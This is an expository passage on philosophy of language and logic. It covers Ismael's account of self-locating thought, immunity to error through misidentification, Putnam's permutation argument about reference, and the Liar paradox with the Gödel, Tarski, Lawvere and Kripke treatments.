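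The robot never uses "I", "this" or "here". If the board shows that the red robot is trailing sugar from a torn bag, the red robot mends its bag. Perry didn't mend his until he thought "I am making a mess". Teller opposes the argument that, because we need such thoughts, there must be special facts that no third-person description can capture. The robots manage without the thoughts, so the need for them can't establish the facts. Teller adds that anyone who denies that the robots really act needs an independent argument, because Perry's example can't be used both to show that action requires "I" and to show that the robots aren't acting.

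Ismael agrees that action doesn't strictly require the first person, and says that Teller's robots illustrate one of the book's themes, that indexicals link information tied to the agent's situation with information that isn't. The example is still less damaging to Perry than it looks, because the red robot's wiring serves the function of "I" by ensuring that a report about the stamping robot controls only the red robot's wheels. Teller shows that this function doesn't require a special word or a special kind of fact, but some part of the robot still has to perform it.

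If two robots stamped at once, the red robot might also mistake the green robot's position for its own, a kind of mistake people can't make about their own headaches.

### Why nobody mistakes another person's headache for their own

In *The Blue Book*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who, after an accident, feels a pain in their arm, sees a neighbour's broken arm at their side and mistakes it for their own. By contrast, it seems to make no sense to ask, "Are you sure that it is you who has a toothache?" Sydney Shoemaker defined this kind of mistake in 1968. A speaker who says "a is F" makes an error through misidentification if they know that some particular thing is F, and go wrong only because they mistakenly think that "a" refers to that thing. A statement is immune to this error if this can't happen.

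Immunity depends on how the speaker knows. Someone who feels a headache can't be wrong about whose it is, but someone who infers "I have a migraine" from a brain scan can be, because the scan may be another patient's.

Anscombe thought this immunity showed that "I" does not refer to anything. Ismael's paper on immunity to error summarizes Anscombe's argument. All reference works through a representation of the object, such as a description, and any such representation might fit the wrong object. "I" carries no such risk, so it doesn't refer. The weak point is the claim that all reference works this way, since [I] refers to its sentence without any description.

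But [I] alone doesn't solve the puzzle. "I am in pain" is about a person, who existed before the thought and will probably outlast it. Ismael therefore adds a point about moving information between media, using telephone numbers as an example. The Tucson directory lists seven-digit numbers. A directory for the whole United States needs ten, because it has to show which area each number belongs to.

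A clerk copying Tucson phone numbers into the national directory writes "local code" in front of every number, and later replaces those words with 520. The clerk can assign a number to the wrong city only at the second step, by misremembering the code, because writing "local code" doesn't pick out a city.

Ismael thinks that experience is like the local directory. A pain is just there, with no place in it for the name of its owner. Thought is like the national directory, because a thought about pain has to be about someone's pain. So the thinker makes two moves:

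1. From feeling pain to "I am in pain".
2. From "I am in pain" to "Jenann Ismael is in pain".

"I" corresponds to "local code". It means, roughly, whoever has these very thoughts and experiences, so someone who feels a pain and thinks "I am in pain" can't pick the wrong person. The person's name corresponds to 520, and an amnesiac could get it wrong. Like "I", "here" is safe when a speaker looking out of the window says "It's raining here", because it refers to the place the speaker can learn about by looking.

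This explains the immunity without positing a special inner object that only its owner can perceive. But the first move is safe only if there are people who have pains, and Anscombe's deeper worry was whether there are, since we are aware of the pain but not of an owner. Ismael concedes the point, because any argument for adding the owner would already use a picture of the world with persons in it and so would be circular. We can still explain why the picture is useful. An animal that separates itself from the world can tell whether its experience changed because something else moved or because it moved. Dualists and materialists could both accept Ismael's explanation, so the immunity doesn't support either side.

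### The cogito and the thinker who lasts

Descartes hoped to learn from "I think" what kind of thing he was. In Ismael's reconstruction, he defines himself as the thing whose existence becomes evident whenever he tries to doubt it. He can doubt that any body exists, so he concludes that he isn't a body.

Anscombe objects that a purely reflexive "I" guarantees only the present thought. Ismael replies that we freely treat the "I" in one of our thoughts as interchangeable with the "I" in another. Something has to exclude other people's thoughts, and Ismael proposes that the wiring inside the head does this. My memory of breakfast reaches my present thoughts through direct causal links, while yours can reach them only if you say or do something I can perceive. On this view, a self is the stream of thoughts and experiences that these direct links connect, and "I" refers to the stream that includes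 the present thought. Similarly, someone who points at one stretch of water and says "this river" refers to the whole river.

Users of "I" don't need to know any of this. Ismael imagines trees that sense the weather around them and hear from birds about the weather elsewhere. A tree could attach "here" to whatever it senses directly, and to nothing it hears from the birds, without any idea what a place is. It would never confuse two places, because it never moves. If someone later explained to it what places are, it would learn something new. Ismael argues that any account of what holds a self together will likewise seem open to doubt, since we have used "I" successfully all our lives without it.

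That undermines Descartes' argument, because if we can refer to ourselves without knowing what we are, we may turn out to be physical even though we can doubt that bodies exist. But the reply doesn't restore the guarantee Descartes wanted. A present thought guarantees only a stream at least one thought long. Whether the stream also has a past and a future depends on the wiring, which could have been different.

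Price accepts this picture of the self but suspects that the argument for it begs the question. The trees can safely swap their "here"s if they all stand in one place or if each can already tell its own uses of "here" from those of other trees. People don't share one head, so the comparison seems to work only if thinkers can already tell which "I"-thoughts are theirs. Price suggests a simpler explanation. Only something that lasts could wonder whether two of its thoughts have the same subject, so the question already presupposes a lasting self.

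Price illustrates this with a school in which each grade always uses the same classroom. When the children in the Grade 3 room talk about what "this class" will do next year, they may mean themselves, who will be in Grade 4, or next year's Grade 3, who will be different children. On either reading, a class that says "this class" can't fail to refer to itself.

Ismael replies that "this class" is ambiguous, and that a child who doesn't know which meaning is intended can't say whether she will be in this class next year. "I" has no such ambiguity. Ismael compares two ways of keeping a child out of a forbidden area. Teaching the child a rule works only if the child knows where the boundary is, but locking the door works even if the child doesn't. The wiring of the head is like the locked door, because it keeps "I" unambiguous without anyone having to apply a test for sameness of self.

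This answers the charge of circularity, because we can describe the connections between mental states without mentioning selves, by saying whether information passes from one to another directly or through perception. But it also brings Ismael closer to Price. If the thoughts connected directly are mine by definition, it is no surprise that I never mistake someone else's for my own. These connections could also change. Ismael admits that if people could buy and upload each other's memories, or if one person's stream could split in two, our notion of a lasting self might no longer apply.

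Ismael and the philosopher John Pollock argued in a joint paper that our reasoning would work equally well if "I" referred to nothing. In her list of papers, *Self, Mind, Reflexivity* (2025), Ismael comments that she still accepts much of the argument but thinks "I" refers to something, though not to the brain or the body.

Another difficulty is how much a single "I" can cover. Millgram (2008), in *Ismael's Anscombian and Dennettian Selves*, distinguishes the minimal self that goes with "I" from the richer self that people describe when they say who they are. The minimal self pools information. If I believe that it is raining and that the shops are shut, I can conclude that it is raining and the shops are shut. No such rule connects my beliefs with yours. The richer self often keeps information apart. A defence lawyer may believe a piece of hearsay at home and rightly ignore it in court.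 The richer self can also pool information across people, as when a professional doesn't remember or care whether a fact came from a colleague's article or her own observation.

Millgram concludes that the two selves come from different and conflicting strategies for managing information, and that philosophers will fail if they try to reach conclusions about the richer self from the certainty of the minimal "I". Ismael largely agrees. She says her account makes room for many overlapping selves, which would be hard to understand if the self were a single object. This strengthens the case against Descartes, but it makes the rule that "I" can be swapped freely harder to defend. The lawyer who says "I have no view about his guilt" in court and "I'm sure he did it" at dinner will contradict herself if she combines the two statements.

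### Arguments for dualism

For Ismael, a dot on a map locates the map, or the model, that contains it. The "self" in "self-location" doesn't name an object any more than the "self" in "self-supporting" does. Ismael suggests that the idea of a soul inside the body may partly come from a natural mistake about the dot. People who use the map take the dot to stand for themselves and then wonder what it names. They reason that it can't name a body, because they could know where every body in the world was and still not know which one was theirs. They conclude that it must name something else, which lives in a body and looks out.

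Philosophers have offered more careful arguments, such as Frank Jackson's about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Jackson argued that if she already knew all the physical facts, there must be facts that aren't physical.

On Ismael's account, Mary gains the self-locating thought "This is what it's like to see red," which connects a quality she is experiencing with a description she already had. Lena also learned something when she thought "This is the chapel," although she had memorised the complete plan of the hospital, and nobody would conclude that the hospital contained an extra chapel. Ismael can therefore explain why Mary's thought is informative without positing anything extra in the world.

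The comparison is imperfect because the chapel was on Lena's plan from the start, while a dualist denies that the look of red was ever on Mary's. The reply shows that Mary's surprise doesn't prove dualism, but not that the look of red is physical.

Ismael compares experience to the surface of a mirror that covers one wall of a room. The image of an apple 2 metres in front of the mirror appears 2 metres behind the mirror, and the apple and its image get closer together as the apple approaches the surface. Points on the surface itself coincide with their images, so the surface belongs both to the room and to the reflected scene. Ismael proposes that experience is likewise both an event in the world, with causes and effects, and the medium in which the world appears to us. A thinker can move between these two levels by switching attention between the apple and how the apple looks.

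As Ismael says, none of this amounts to a theory of what consciousness is. She thinks many systems steer by a model of themselves without being conscious. She also accepts that two people's colour experiences could be systematically swapped, so that ripe tomatoes look to one the way grass looks to the other. They could never find this out by describing their experiences to each other, because they have no shared experience to use as a reference point. Scientists can study how the brain tells red from green, but in Ismael's view the only answer to "What is it like to see red?" is to look at something red and think, "It's like this."

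## Can reflexive thought settle what our words refer to?

Ismael also uses thoughts such as "It's like this" to explain how words come to refer to things. She is responding to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in the late 1970s that nothing speakers believe or observe can settle what their words refer to. If Putnam is right, "dog" could refer to cats, and all our true sentences would still be true as long as our other words changed their reference to match.

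### One theory, many interpretations

An *interpretation* of a language assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. This set is the predicate's *extension*, so the usual extension of "dog" is the set of dogs. The extension of a relation word such as "chases" is a set of pairs. A *model* of a theory is an interpretation that makes every sentence of the theory true. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent theory in first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "every" and "some", has at least one model. Most such theories have many models.

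Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) starts from a puzzle in mathematics. Set theorists can prove that there are too many real numbers to pair off with the whole numbers. But by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, if set theory has a model, it has one with no more objects than there are whole numbers. Someone outside that model could pair off its "real numbers" with the whole numbers. This doesn't contradict the proof, which in this model rules out only pairings that are among the model's own objects. Still, "uncountable" applies in this model to sets that we can count from outside, so the axioms don't determine what the word means.

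Words for animals have the same problem. Suppose a world contains only Rex the dog, Tib the cat and Pip the mouse. Rex chases Tib, Tib chases Pip, and there is no other chasing. The language has the animals' three names and two predicates, "dog" and "chases". We can change the intended interpretation by simultaneously replacing Rex with Tib, Tib with Pip, and Pip with Rex throughout. A rearrangement like this, which sends different objects to different objects and leaves none out, is a *permutation*.

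| Expression | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | Rex | Tib |
| "Tib" | Tib | Pip |
| "Pip" | Pip | Rex |
| "dog" | Rex | Tib |
| "chases" | (Rex, Tib), (Tib, Pip) | (Tib, Pip), (Pip, Rex) |

"Rex is a dog" is now about Tib, and is true because Tib is in the new extension of "dog". "Rex chases Tib" is true because the new extension of "chases" includes (Tib, Pip). "Pip chases Rex" is still false because that extension does not include (Rex, Tib). "Chases" no longer stands for chasing, because it applies to the mouse and the dog.

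The same thing happens with any permutation p. A name for the object a becomes a name for p(a), and a predicate that applied to a now applies to p(a). Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values, and so do sentences built from them with "not" and "and". Sentences with "every" and "some" keep theirs too, because p reaches every object in the world. Three objects have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 permutations, including the one that moves nothing, and ten objects have 3,628,800.

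Sher points out in *The model-theoretic argument* that permutations don't affect "something", "identical" or words for numbers of things. "Dog" applies to exactly one animal under all six interpretations, so the theory settles how many things it applies to, but not which one.

Watching Rex chase Tib doesn't help us choose among the six interpretations, because our report of it is true under all of them. Putnam also considers a stricter requirement, under which words such as "red" and "touches" must keep their usual extensions among the things people can observe. The reference of words for unobservable things, such as "electron", can still vary. If the only fixed evidence is our sensations, the reference of "cat" and "dog" can vary too.

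Putnam argued against *metaphysical realism*, the view that even an ideal theory, one that passed every test people could devise, might be false. If the ideal theory has a model with as many objects as the world contains, we can replace the model's objects with the world's, one for one, and get an interpretation that makes the theory true of the world. Putnam asked what it could mean to call the theory false if nothing we believe or observe excludes this interpretation.

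### Why a theory of reference doesn't help

Speakers could try to exclude the unwanted interpretations by adding the sentence "'Dog' refers to dogs" to their theory. Suppose we add the word "dog" to the objects in Rex's world, and the permutation leaves it where it is. Before the permutation, "refers to" linked the word to Rex. Afterwards it links the word to Tib, but "dogs" also stands for Tib now, so the sentence is still true. As Ismael notes, the sentence is true however we interpret "dog", so believing it doesn't tell us how to interpret the word.

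Roughly, on a causal theory of reference, "dog" refers to dogs because dogs cause people to say "dog". Putnam replies that this is "just adding more theory". The permutation also changes the extension of "causes", so that it links cats to people's uses of "dog". A theory that contains the word "causes" can't attach other words to their objects unless "causes" already refers to causation.

Causal theorists hold that causation attaches words to things, whether or not anyone describes the causal links. A frog's inner image of a fly can represent flies because of causal links that the frog knows nothing about. Putnam thought this amounted to hoping that the world would fix an interpretation for us. He wrote, "We interpret our languages or nothing does." This is more a statement of the disagreement than an argument against the causal theory, because causal links exist whether or not we can say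 which of them matter.

Sher traces the problem to the use of models for a purpose they don't suit. Alfred Tarski used them to study logical consequence. One sentence follows from another if it is true in every model in which the other is true. To study this, we have to keep the meanings of "not" and "every" fixed across models and disregard what "dog" refers to, so we can't use the models to find out what "dog" refers to.

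Sher adds that a theory of reference consists of sentences that already have meanings. We can take the word "cause" from other theories, use it to study reference, and later revise our understanding of causes based on what we learn. Sher accepts that some words must have a meaning before such work begins. Ismael tries to explain how the earliest of these words could get their meaning.

### Starting from the present experience

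Someone can interpret a map by reading its legend, or by standing on a hill and pointing first to a church and then to a cross on the map. Either way, they rely on language or sight, which lies outside the map and gives them access to both the map and the landscape. On Putnam's view, thinkers have nothing similar for their own thoughts, because they can pick out an object only through another mental representation. For example, a child who learns "dog" connects the word with images, sounds and smells.

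Ismael points out that Putnam's argument is about languages that lack [I], the symbol that refers to the sentence containing it. In those languages, every name gets its object from the interpretation, and a permutation can replace that object with another. But the object of [I] is present wherever [I] occurs. An interpretation that assigns Rex to [I] breaks the rule for using the symbol.

Ismael extends the point to "here", "now" and "This is what it's like to taste salt", because the place, the time and the taste are also present when the thought occurs. She calls such items *semantic anchors*. Semantic descent is possible at these anchors, so the search for an interpretation can stop there.

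From these anchors, Ismael works outwards:

1. The thinker forms a concept of an experience by using the experience as a sample. Rupert's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares this to a sentence that describes a man's hair as being as black as the ink on the page. Readers learn the colour by looking at the sentence.
2. The thinker forms a concept of whatever causes the experience. Saltiness is the property that causes this taste.
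3. The thinker allows for misleading conditions. Food can taste odd just after people brush their teeth, so saltiness becomes the property that causes this taste when the palate is clear.
4. The thinker locates other things by their relations to the anchors.

The last step works like surveying. Suppose two towns lie 6 kilometres apart on an east–west road, and a well is 5 kilometres from each. The well must be 4 kilometres north or south of the point midway between the towns. Its distance from a third town, away from the road, would determine which. Ismael's rule is that a space with n dimensions needs n points of reference, as long as no symmetry remains. The plane has two dimensions, but the road is a line of symmetry, so two towns aren't enough.

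Anchors also let people invent new symbols. A paint company with a chart of coloured patches can number the patches and then order paint by number. Ismael agrees with causal theorists that a frog needs no such conventions to keep track of flies. She thinks people differ from frogs because they can examine and change their own ways of representing things.

This is also why she rejects a purely causal theory for people, which seems to leave them no say in what their thoughts are about. Rupert replies that causal theorists can allow people such a say. A chemist who designs a test for a substance has deliberately set up a causal link between the substance and her later thoughts about it.

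### Does [I] need an interpretation first?

A sceptic can ask why [I] refers to the sentence that contains it. If we answer with the rule "[I] refers to the sentence in which it occurs", the sceptic can reinterpret "occurs in" as "occurs just above", so that [I] refers to the next sentence on the page. Pointing out that the sentence containing [I] is already there doesn't help, because a chalk mark is also present on the blackboard but isn't about itself.

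Ismael can answer that nobody has to state the rule, because it can be built into the way a mind works, like the rule for the dot on a map. A thinker who reads "[I] contain four words" and then counts the words of that sentence is already using [I] correctly. This is a good answer, but it relies on facts about how the thinker uses [I], and causal theorists use the same kind of facts to explain the reference of "dog". If such facts can fix the reference of [I] without a theory, the causal theorist can ask why they can't do the same for "dog". The two cases still differ in that a fox at dusk can cause someone to say "dog", while no intermediate cause can lead [I] to the wrong sentence.

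Anchors in experience face another difficulty, which Putnam takes from Wittgenstein. Someone concentrates on a sensation and thinks, "By 'red' I mean whatever is like this." The experience of seeing a ripe tomato resembles that of seeing a fire engine in colour and that of seeing an unripe tomato in shape. So the thinker needs to settle which kind of likeness counts, as well as having the sensation.

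On Rupert's reading, Ismael leaves this to psychology. Each person finds some experiences more alike than others, as a brute fact, and a concept of an experience may cover whatever that person is disposed to group with the sample. These dispositions needn't settle every case, since Ismael accepts some vagueness in such concepts provided that people can still find their way around. Such vagueness may not matter to someone looking for the salt, but a chemist who claims that salt is sodium chloride needs "salt" to refer to a definite substance.

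### Do we need "cause" before we can build outwards?

Saltiness was described as the *property* that *causes* a certain taste. Rupert asks how this description can pick anything out unless the thinker's concepts of property and cause already refer to something definite and, if they do, where that reference comes from.

We can measure how much depends on "causes" by adding two sounds to Rex's world, a bark that Rex causes and a miaow that Tib causes. Suppose that someone hears both and has anchored a term to each. There are now five objects, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations. All of them keep every sentence true, but only some keep the reference of particular terms:

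| Terms that must keep their reference | Permutations left |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| The terms for the two sounds | 6 |
| "causes" | 2 |
| "causes" and the terms for the two sounds | 1 |

With only the sounds anchored, we can still rearrange the animals in all six ways, as before. "The animal that causes this bark" could refer to Pip, as long as we reinterpret "causes" to match. With only "causes" fixed, we can still swap Rex with Tib and the bark with the miaow together. With the sounds and "causes" all fixed, only the intended interpretation is left. Anchoring the sounds therefore helps, but it can't pick out even one animal unless the reference of "causes" is fixed too.

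Ismael accepts this consequence. She holds that the concept of cause must have a reflexive anchor, which requires an example of causation within experience. A pinprick making someone wince might be one. David Hume would have objected that we feel the prick and then the wince, but never a connection between them. Even if Hume was wrong, the thinker still has to extend the concept from pinpricks and winces to salt crystals and tongues, which requires knowing which kind of likeness counts. The difficulty about "red" therefore also arises for "cause", where it matters more because every concept of an outer property depends on the concept of cause.

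The conditions in the third step raise a similar problem. To think "when the palate is clear", a thinker needs a concept of a clear palate. If that concept also holds only under certain conditions, the thinker needs concepts of those conditions, and so on. Rupert isn't certain that this regress is vicious, but he doubts that children learn concepts this way. A child who calls a white wall green because of the lighting is mistaken about what is green; she doesn't have a special concept of green-in-this-light. Rupert prefers the view that causal links attach the concepts of cause and property directly to causes and properties, so the thinker doesn't have to build those concepts from experience.

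### Two replies without anchors

David Lewis accepted Putnam's reasoning but drew a different conclusion. *Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen 1997) reconstructs his argument. We can introduce a new word by describing its object in words we already have, as when detectives agree to call whoever committed a string of burglaries "the Magpie". Lewis uses the term *global descriptivism* for the view that the whole language works this way, with our words referring to whatever would make our total theory true. Putnam showed that an interpretation that makes the theory true is almost always available, so if global descriptivism were right, an ideal theory couldn't be false. Lewis was sure that it could be, and concluded that something other than our beliefs must help to fix reference.

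His candidate was *naturalness*. A collection is natural to the extent that its members have something important in common, as dogs or electrons do, and as a teapot, the planet Mars and every third pigeon don't. Lewis held that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural collections. He is saying that naturalness itself, a feature of the world, makes some interpretations better than others. He isn't proposing that we add a sentence about naturalness to our theory, since Putnam could reinterpret that sentence like any other.

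Naturalness has to apply to whole interpretations. Suppose a permutation swaps every cat with a dog. "Dog" then refers to cats, and cats are as natural a kind as dogs. But "heavier than" now has to hold between a cat and a horse whenever the dog swapped with that cat is heavier than the horse. Words for weight, distance and time would all stand for equally strange relations, so this interpretation is much less natural overall.

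Lewis's reply could also supply what Ismael's anchors lack. If the most natural kind of likeness counts, a single sample of red or of causation might be enough to fix what the word refers to. But a thinker can't discover by reflection which kinds of likeness are natural, so part of what fixes reference would lie outside the mind. The proposal also requires some properties to be more natural than others, whether or not anyone cares about the difference.

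van Fraassen thinks that we don't need this assumption. He distinguishes between the existence of an interpretation and our ability to specify one. A perfect sphere in geometry has infinitely many possible coordinate systems, but we can't choose one by saying which point is the north pole, because nothing distinguishes any point from the others. On the Earth we can, because we can identify a place independently.

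The same distinction leads to a dilemma for Putnam. If we can't describe the things in the world, we can't specify any interpretation that assigns them to our words. If we can describe them, we can tell a right interpretation from a wrong one, since an interpretation of our own language is wrong unless it assigns dogs to "dog". For example, to understand the permuted column in the table for Rex's world, a reader has to know that "Tib" refers to Tib, who is a cat, and so can see that the column assigns the wrong animal to "dog".

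Van Fraassen adds that a theory isn't true merely because some interpretation makes it true. For example, a theory that includes the sentence "The total number of dinosaurs was a multiple of 17" is false if the number wasn't a multiple of 17, even if we can make the sentence true by letting "dinosaur" refer to something else.

Putnam had ended with a similar thought, that an interpretation that exchanges cats and dogs is unintended simply because we don't intend "cat" to refer to dogs. But he thought that only people who gave up metaphysical realism could say this. On his alternative, to understand a language is to know how to verify its sentences, so no interpretation is needed to connect words to things. Van Fraassen's reply doesn't require giving up metaphysical realism, only that we are already using the language we are discussing.

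For the same reason, his reply can't help anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language. Putnam's argument does apply to them, but van Fraassen finds nothing paradoxical in that, since nobody would expect the recordings alone to fix a translation. But a psychologist may be in a similar position. Putnam mentions the theory that the brain works like a computer with an inner language, and observes that a computer's program deals only with what is inside the computer. A psychologist can't find out what the symbols of such a language refer to by speaking it. She has to find out what connects them to the world, and causal links and reflexive anchors are both possible answers.

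## When does self-reference leave no consistent answer?

Even if we know what every word in a sentence refers to, we may be unable to call the sentence true or false without contradicting ourselves. The best-known example is the Liar, "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it isn't true, because that is what it means. If it isn't true, then what it means is correct, so it is true.

Self-reference alone doesn't prevent a consistent answer. "This sentence contains five words" is about itself, and we can check it by counting. Saul Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, uses "Jack" as a name for the sentence "Jack is short". The name is legitimate because we can name a string of marks before we decide what they mean, and the sentence is both meaningful and true.

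### Equations for truth values

Let v be the truth value of a sentence that is about itself. If we suppose that the sentence has the value v, we can work out whether what it means is the case, and this gives a value f(v). The supposition is consistent only if v = f(v), so we are looking for a fixed point of f. With two truth values, there are only four possible functions:

| Sentence | Equation | Solutions |
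|---|---|---|
| "This sentence contains five words" | v = true | true |
| "This sentence contains six words" | v = false | false |
| "This sentence is true" | v = v | true, false |
| "This sentence is not true" | v = not-v | none |

Only negation has no fixed point. "This sentence is true", known as the truth-teller, has two solutions, and no fact favours either of them.

The negation may be implicit, as in "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." In standard logic, an if-then sentence with a false second half is true exactly when its first half is false, so the equation is again v = not-v.

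Several sentences can also form a loop. In an old puzzle, the front of a postcard reads "The sentence on the back is true", and the back reads "The sentence on the front is false". The front must have the same truth value as the back, and the back must have the opposite value to the front, so there is no consistent answer. If both sides read "The sentence on the other side is false", there are two solutions, because either side can be true while the other is false. In general, a loop of this kind has no solution if the number of denials is odd, and two if it is even.

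We can't always tell from the wording which function a sentence has. In Kripke's example, Jones says, "Most of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false," and Nixon says, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Suppose Jones has said nothing else about Watergate and Nixon has made four other statements about it.

| False statements among Nixon's other four | Jones's statement |
|---|---|
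| 0 or 1 | False, since at most two of the five are false |
| 2 | True if and only if Nixon's statement about Jones is false |
| 3 or 4 | True, since at least three of the five are false |

In the middle row, Jones is right only if Nixon is wrong about Jones, and Nixon is wrong about Jones only if Jones is wrong. Their statements form a Liar paradox without either man noticing. Kripke concludes that we can't identify paradoxical sentences by their grammar or meaning, because almost any ordinary remark about truth can become paradoxical if the facts are unfavorable enough. Bertrand Russell once asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell thought this was the only falsehood Moore had ever told. Kripke points out that if all Moore's other statements were true, this one was paradoxical.

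In 1985, Stephen Yablo found a paradox that doesn't need a loop. It uses an infinite sequence of sentences, each of which means that all the later ones are untrue. If one of them were true, all the later ones would be untrue. But then the very next sentence would be true, because everything after it would be untrue. So none of the sentences can be true. But if none is true, the first one is true, because all the later ones are untrue. Here f takes an assignment of truth values to the whole sequence and returns another assignment, and it has no fixed point. A finite sequence would be consistent, because the last sentence would have nothing after it, so it would be trivially true and the others would be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), philosophers still disagree about whether Yablo's sentences refer to themselves in some hidden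 way.

### The diagonal lemma and Tarski's theorem

*Notes for talk on Self-Reference at Yablo Conference* (2021) suggests that self-reference may be impossible, despite Kripke's example of the sentence "Jack is short", which is itself named Jack. The Liar would still arise, because Kurt Gödel found a way to build an equivalent sentence that doesn't contain its own name.

Gödel gave every formula of arithmetic a code number, which lets us use statements about numbers as statements about formulas. The *diagonal lemma* applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic. For every property P that the theory can express, there is a sentence S for which the theory proves

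S ↔ P("S")

where "S" now stands for the code number of S. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a formula with a blank, such as "x is even", and suppose that its code number is 70. Filling the blank with the formula's own number gives "70 is even". Call the code number of this new sentence d(70). Working out d(n) from n is a mechanical calculation, so arithmetic can express it.
2. Let Q be the formula "d(x) has property P", and let q be the code number of Q.
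3. Fill the blank in Q with q. The result is the sentence S, "d(q) has property P".
4. By the definition of d, d(q) is the code number of Q with its blank filled by q, which is S. The theory can carry out this calculation, so it proves that S holds if and only if the number of S has property P.

S contains q, the code number of Q, and a recipe for calculating the code number of S from q. It doesn't contain its own code number. A quine avoids quoting itself in full in the same way.

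Alfred Tarski thought that any adequate definition of truth must imply every sentence of the form

T("S") ↔ S

where T means "is true". "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" is an example. This pattern is known as *schema T*. Tarski's theorem is that no consistent theory that includes arithmetic can contain schema T for all its own sentences. Suppose that one did. By the diagonal lemma, with "not true" as the property, there is a sentence L for which the theory proves L ↔ not-T("L"). By schema T, it also proves L ↔ T("L"). It therefore proves T("L") ↔ not-T("L"), which is a contradiction.

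"Provable" doesn't produce the same paradox as "true", because a sentence can be true without being provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can express "is provable", and the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that is true if and only if it is unprovable. If arithmetic proves only truths, it can't prove this sentence, so the sentence is true. This is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

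William Lawvere showed in 1969 that all these arguments have the same form. They use a square table with the members of a set A along both sides and a value from a set Y in every cell, where F(a, b) is the value in row a and column b. If every permitted way of assigning values to the columns already appears as a row, then every permitted function σ from Y to Y has a fixed point. Applying σ to each cell on the diagonal gives g(x) = σ(F(x, x)). By assumption, g is one of the rows, say row a. Then F(a, a) = g(a) = σ(F(a, a)), so F(a, a) is a fixed point of σ. It follows that if some σ has no fixed point, at least one permitted assignment is missing from the rows. Georg Cantor's original diagonal argument used rows of the letters m and w, and its σ exchanged the two letters. Roberts's *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* lists Russell's paradox, Gödel's and Tarski's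 theorems and the halting problem among the other special cases. For Tarski's theorem, the rows and columns are formulas with one blank, F(a, b) is the truth value of formula a when the number of formula b fills its blank, and σ is negation. If the language could express its own truth, it could also express g, and negation would have a fixed point.

### Tarski's hierarchy

Tarski avoided the contradiction by dividing language into levels. The lowest language, L₀, has no word for truth. L₁ adds the word "true₁", which applies only to sentences of L₀. L₂ adds "true₂", which applies to sentences of L₀ and L₁, and so on. Nobody can write a Liar, because no language in the series has a word for truth in that same language. "This sentence is not true₁" belongs to L₁, so it isn't true₁, and we can call it true₂ without contradiction. Sentences about their own wording don't cause a contradiction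 either, and Kripke criticises writers who think that Tarski banned self-reference altogether.

But English has only one word "true", and speakers don't attach level numbers to it. If they did, they often wouldn't know which number to choose. Suppose John Dean, Nixon's former lawyer, says, "Everything Nixon says about Watergate is false." Dean would need a higher level than anything Nixon has said about Watergate, and some of Nixon's remarks may have been about whether other people were telling the truth about still other people.

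Sometimes no choice of levels works. Suppose Dean says, "Everything Nixon says about Watergate is false," and Nixon says, "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false." Each man means to include the other's statement, so each statement would have to be on a higher level than the other. Yet we can often tell who is right. If Dean has said anything else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is false too, Dean's statement is true.

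Most logicians now consider the hierarchy too drastic. Glanzberg (2018) defends it in *Complexity and Hierarchy in Truth Predicates*, arguing that hierarchies are better motivated and lead to more workable theories than critics assume.

### Kripke's construction

Kripke keeps a single word "true" and allows some sentences to have no truth value. He imagines teaching the word to someone who has never heard it. The learner may call a sentence true when they may assert the sentence itself, and may deny that it is true when they may deny the sentence. Suppose the learner starts with four sentences. A dash means a sentence has no value yet.

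| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Snow is white. | true | true | true |
| 2. Sentence 1 is true. | – | true | true |
| 3. Sentence 3 is true. | – | – | – |
| 4. Sentence 4 is not true. | – | – | – |

At stage 0, the learner can't apply the word "true" to anything, but can still see that snow is white. At stage 1, the learner applies "true" to the sentences that had the value true at stage 0, so sentence 2 becomes true. At stage 2, the learner can also call sentence 2 true, but none of the four values changes. The learner never assigns a value to sentence 3 or 4, because evaluating either one would require already knowing its value.

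Kripke combines sentences using rules from the logician Stephen Kleene. The negation of a sentence without a value has no value. An "or" sentence is true if either half is true, even if the other half has no value, so "Snow is white or sentence 4 is true" is true from stage 0. Under these rules, a sentence never loses or changes a value once it has one. In a full language, the learner evaluates more sentences at each stage, and the stages continue beyond all the finite ones. "Sentence 1 is true, and so is the sentence that calls it true, and so on for ever" gets a value only after all the finite stages. But the language has only so many sentences, so at some stage the learner has nothing left to add. The sentences that "true" applies to are then exactly the sentences that come out true. This is a fixed point, and the language contains its own truth predicate.

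If the learner starts by assuming that sentence 3 is true, the sentence stays true at every later stage, and the process ends at a different fixed point. The learner could also have assumed that it was false. But if the learner assumes that sentence 4 is true, it comes out false at the next stage. Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if it has a value in the smallest fixed point, the one the learner reaches without these assumptions, and *paradoxical* if it has no value in any fixed point. The truth-teller is neither. Dean's and Nixon's statements are grounded if the facts are as described above, and the stage at which they get their values depends on what else the two men have said.

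Kripke adds a third option, "undefined", which is a fixed point of negation because the negation of undefined is undefined. But we can now write "This sentence is false or undefined". If it is true, it is false or undefined, and if it is false or undefined, it is true, so this function has no fixed point among the three options. Kripke's language avoids this problem only because it has no word for "undefined". Its speakers can't truly say that the Liar is not true, since "Sentence 4 is not true" is sentence 4 and has no value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we have to use a metalanguage to say so, and Kripke acknowledged that this brings back part of Tarski's hierarchy.

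The *revision theory* of Nuel Belnap and Anil Gupta instead keeps two truth values and lets the Liar alternate between them forever, as the forecaster who repeats the last outcome alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. The theory accurately describes how we reason about the Liar, but it doesn't provide a fixed point.

### Gaifman's tokens

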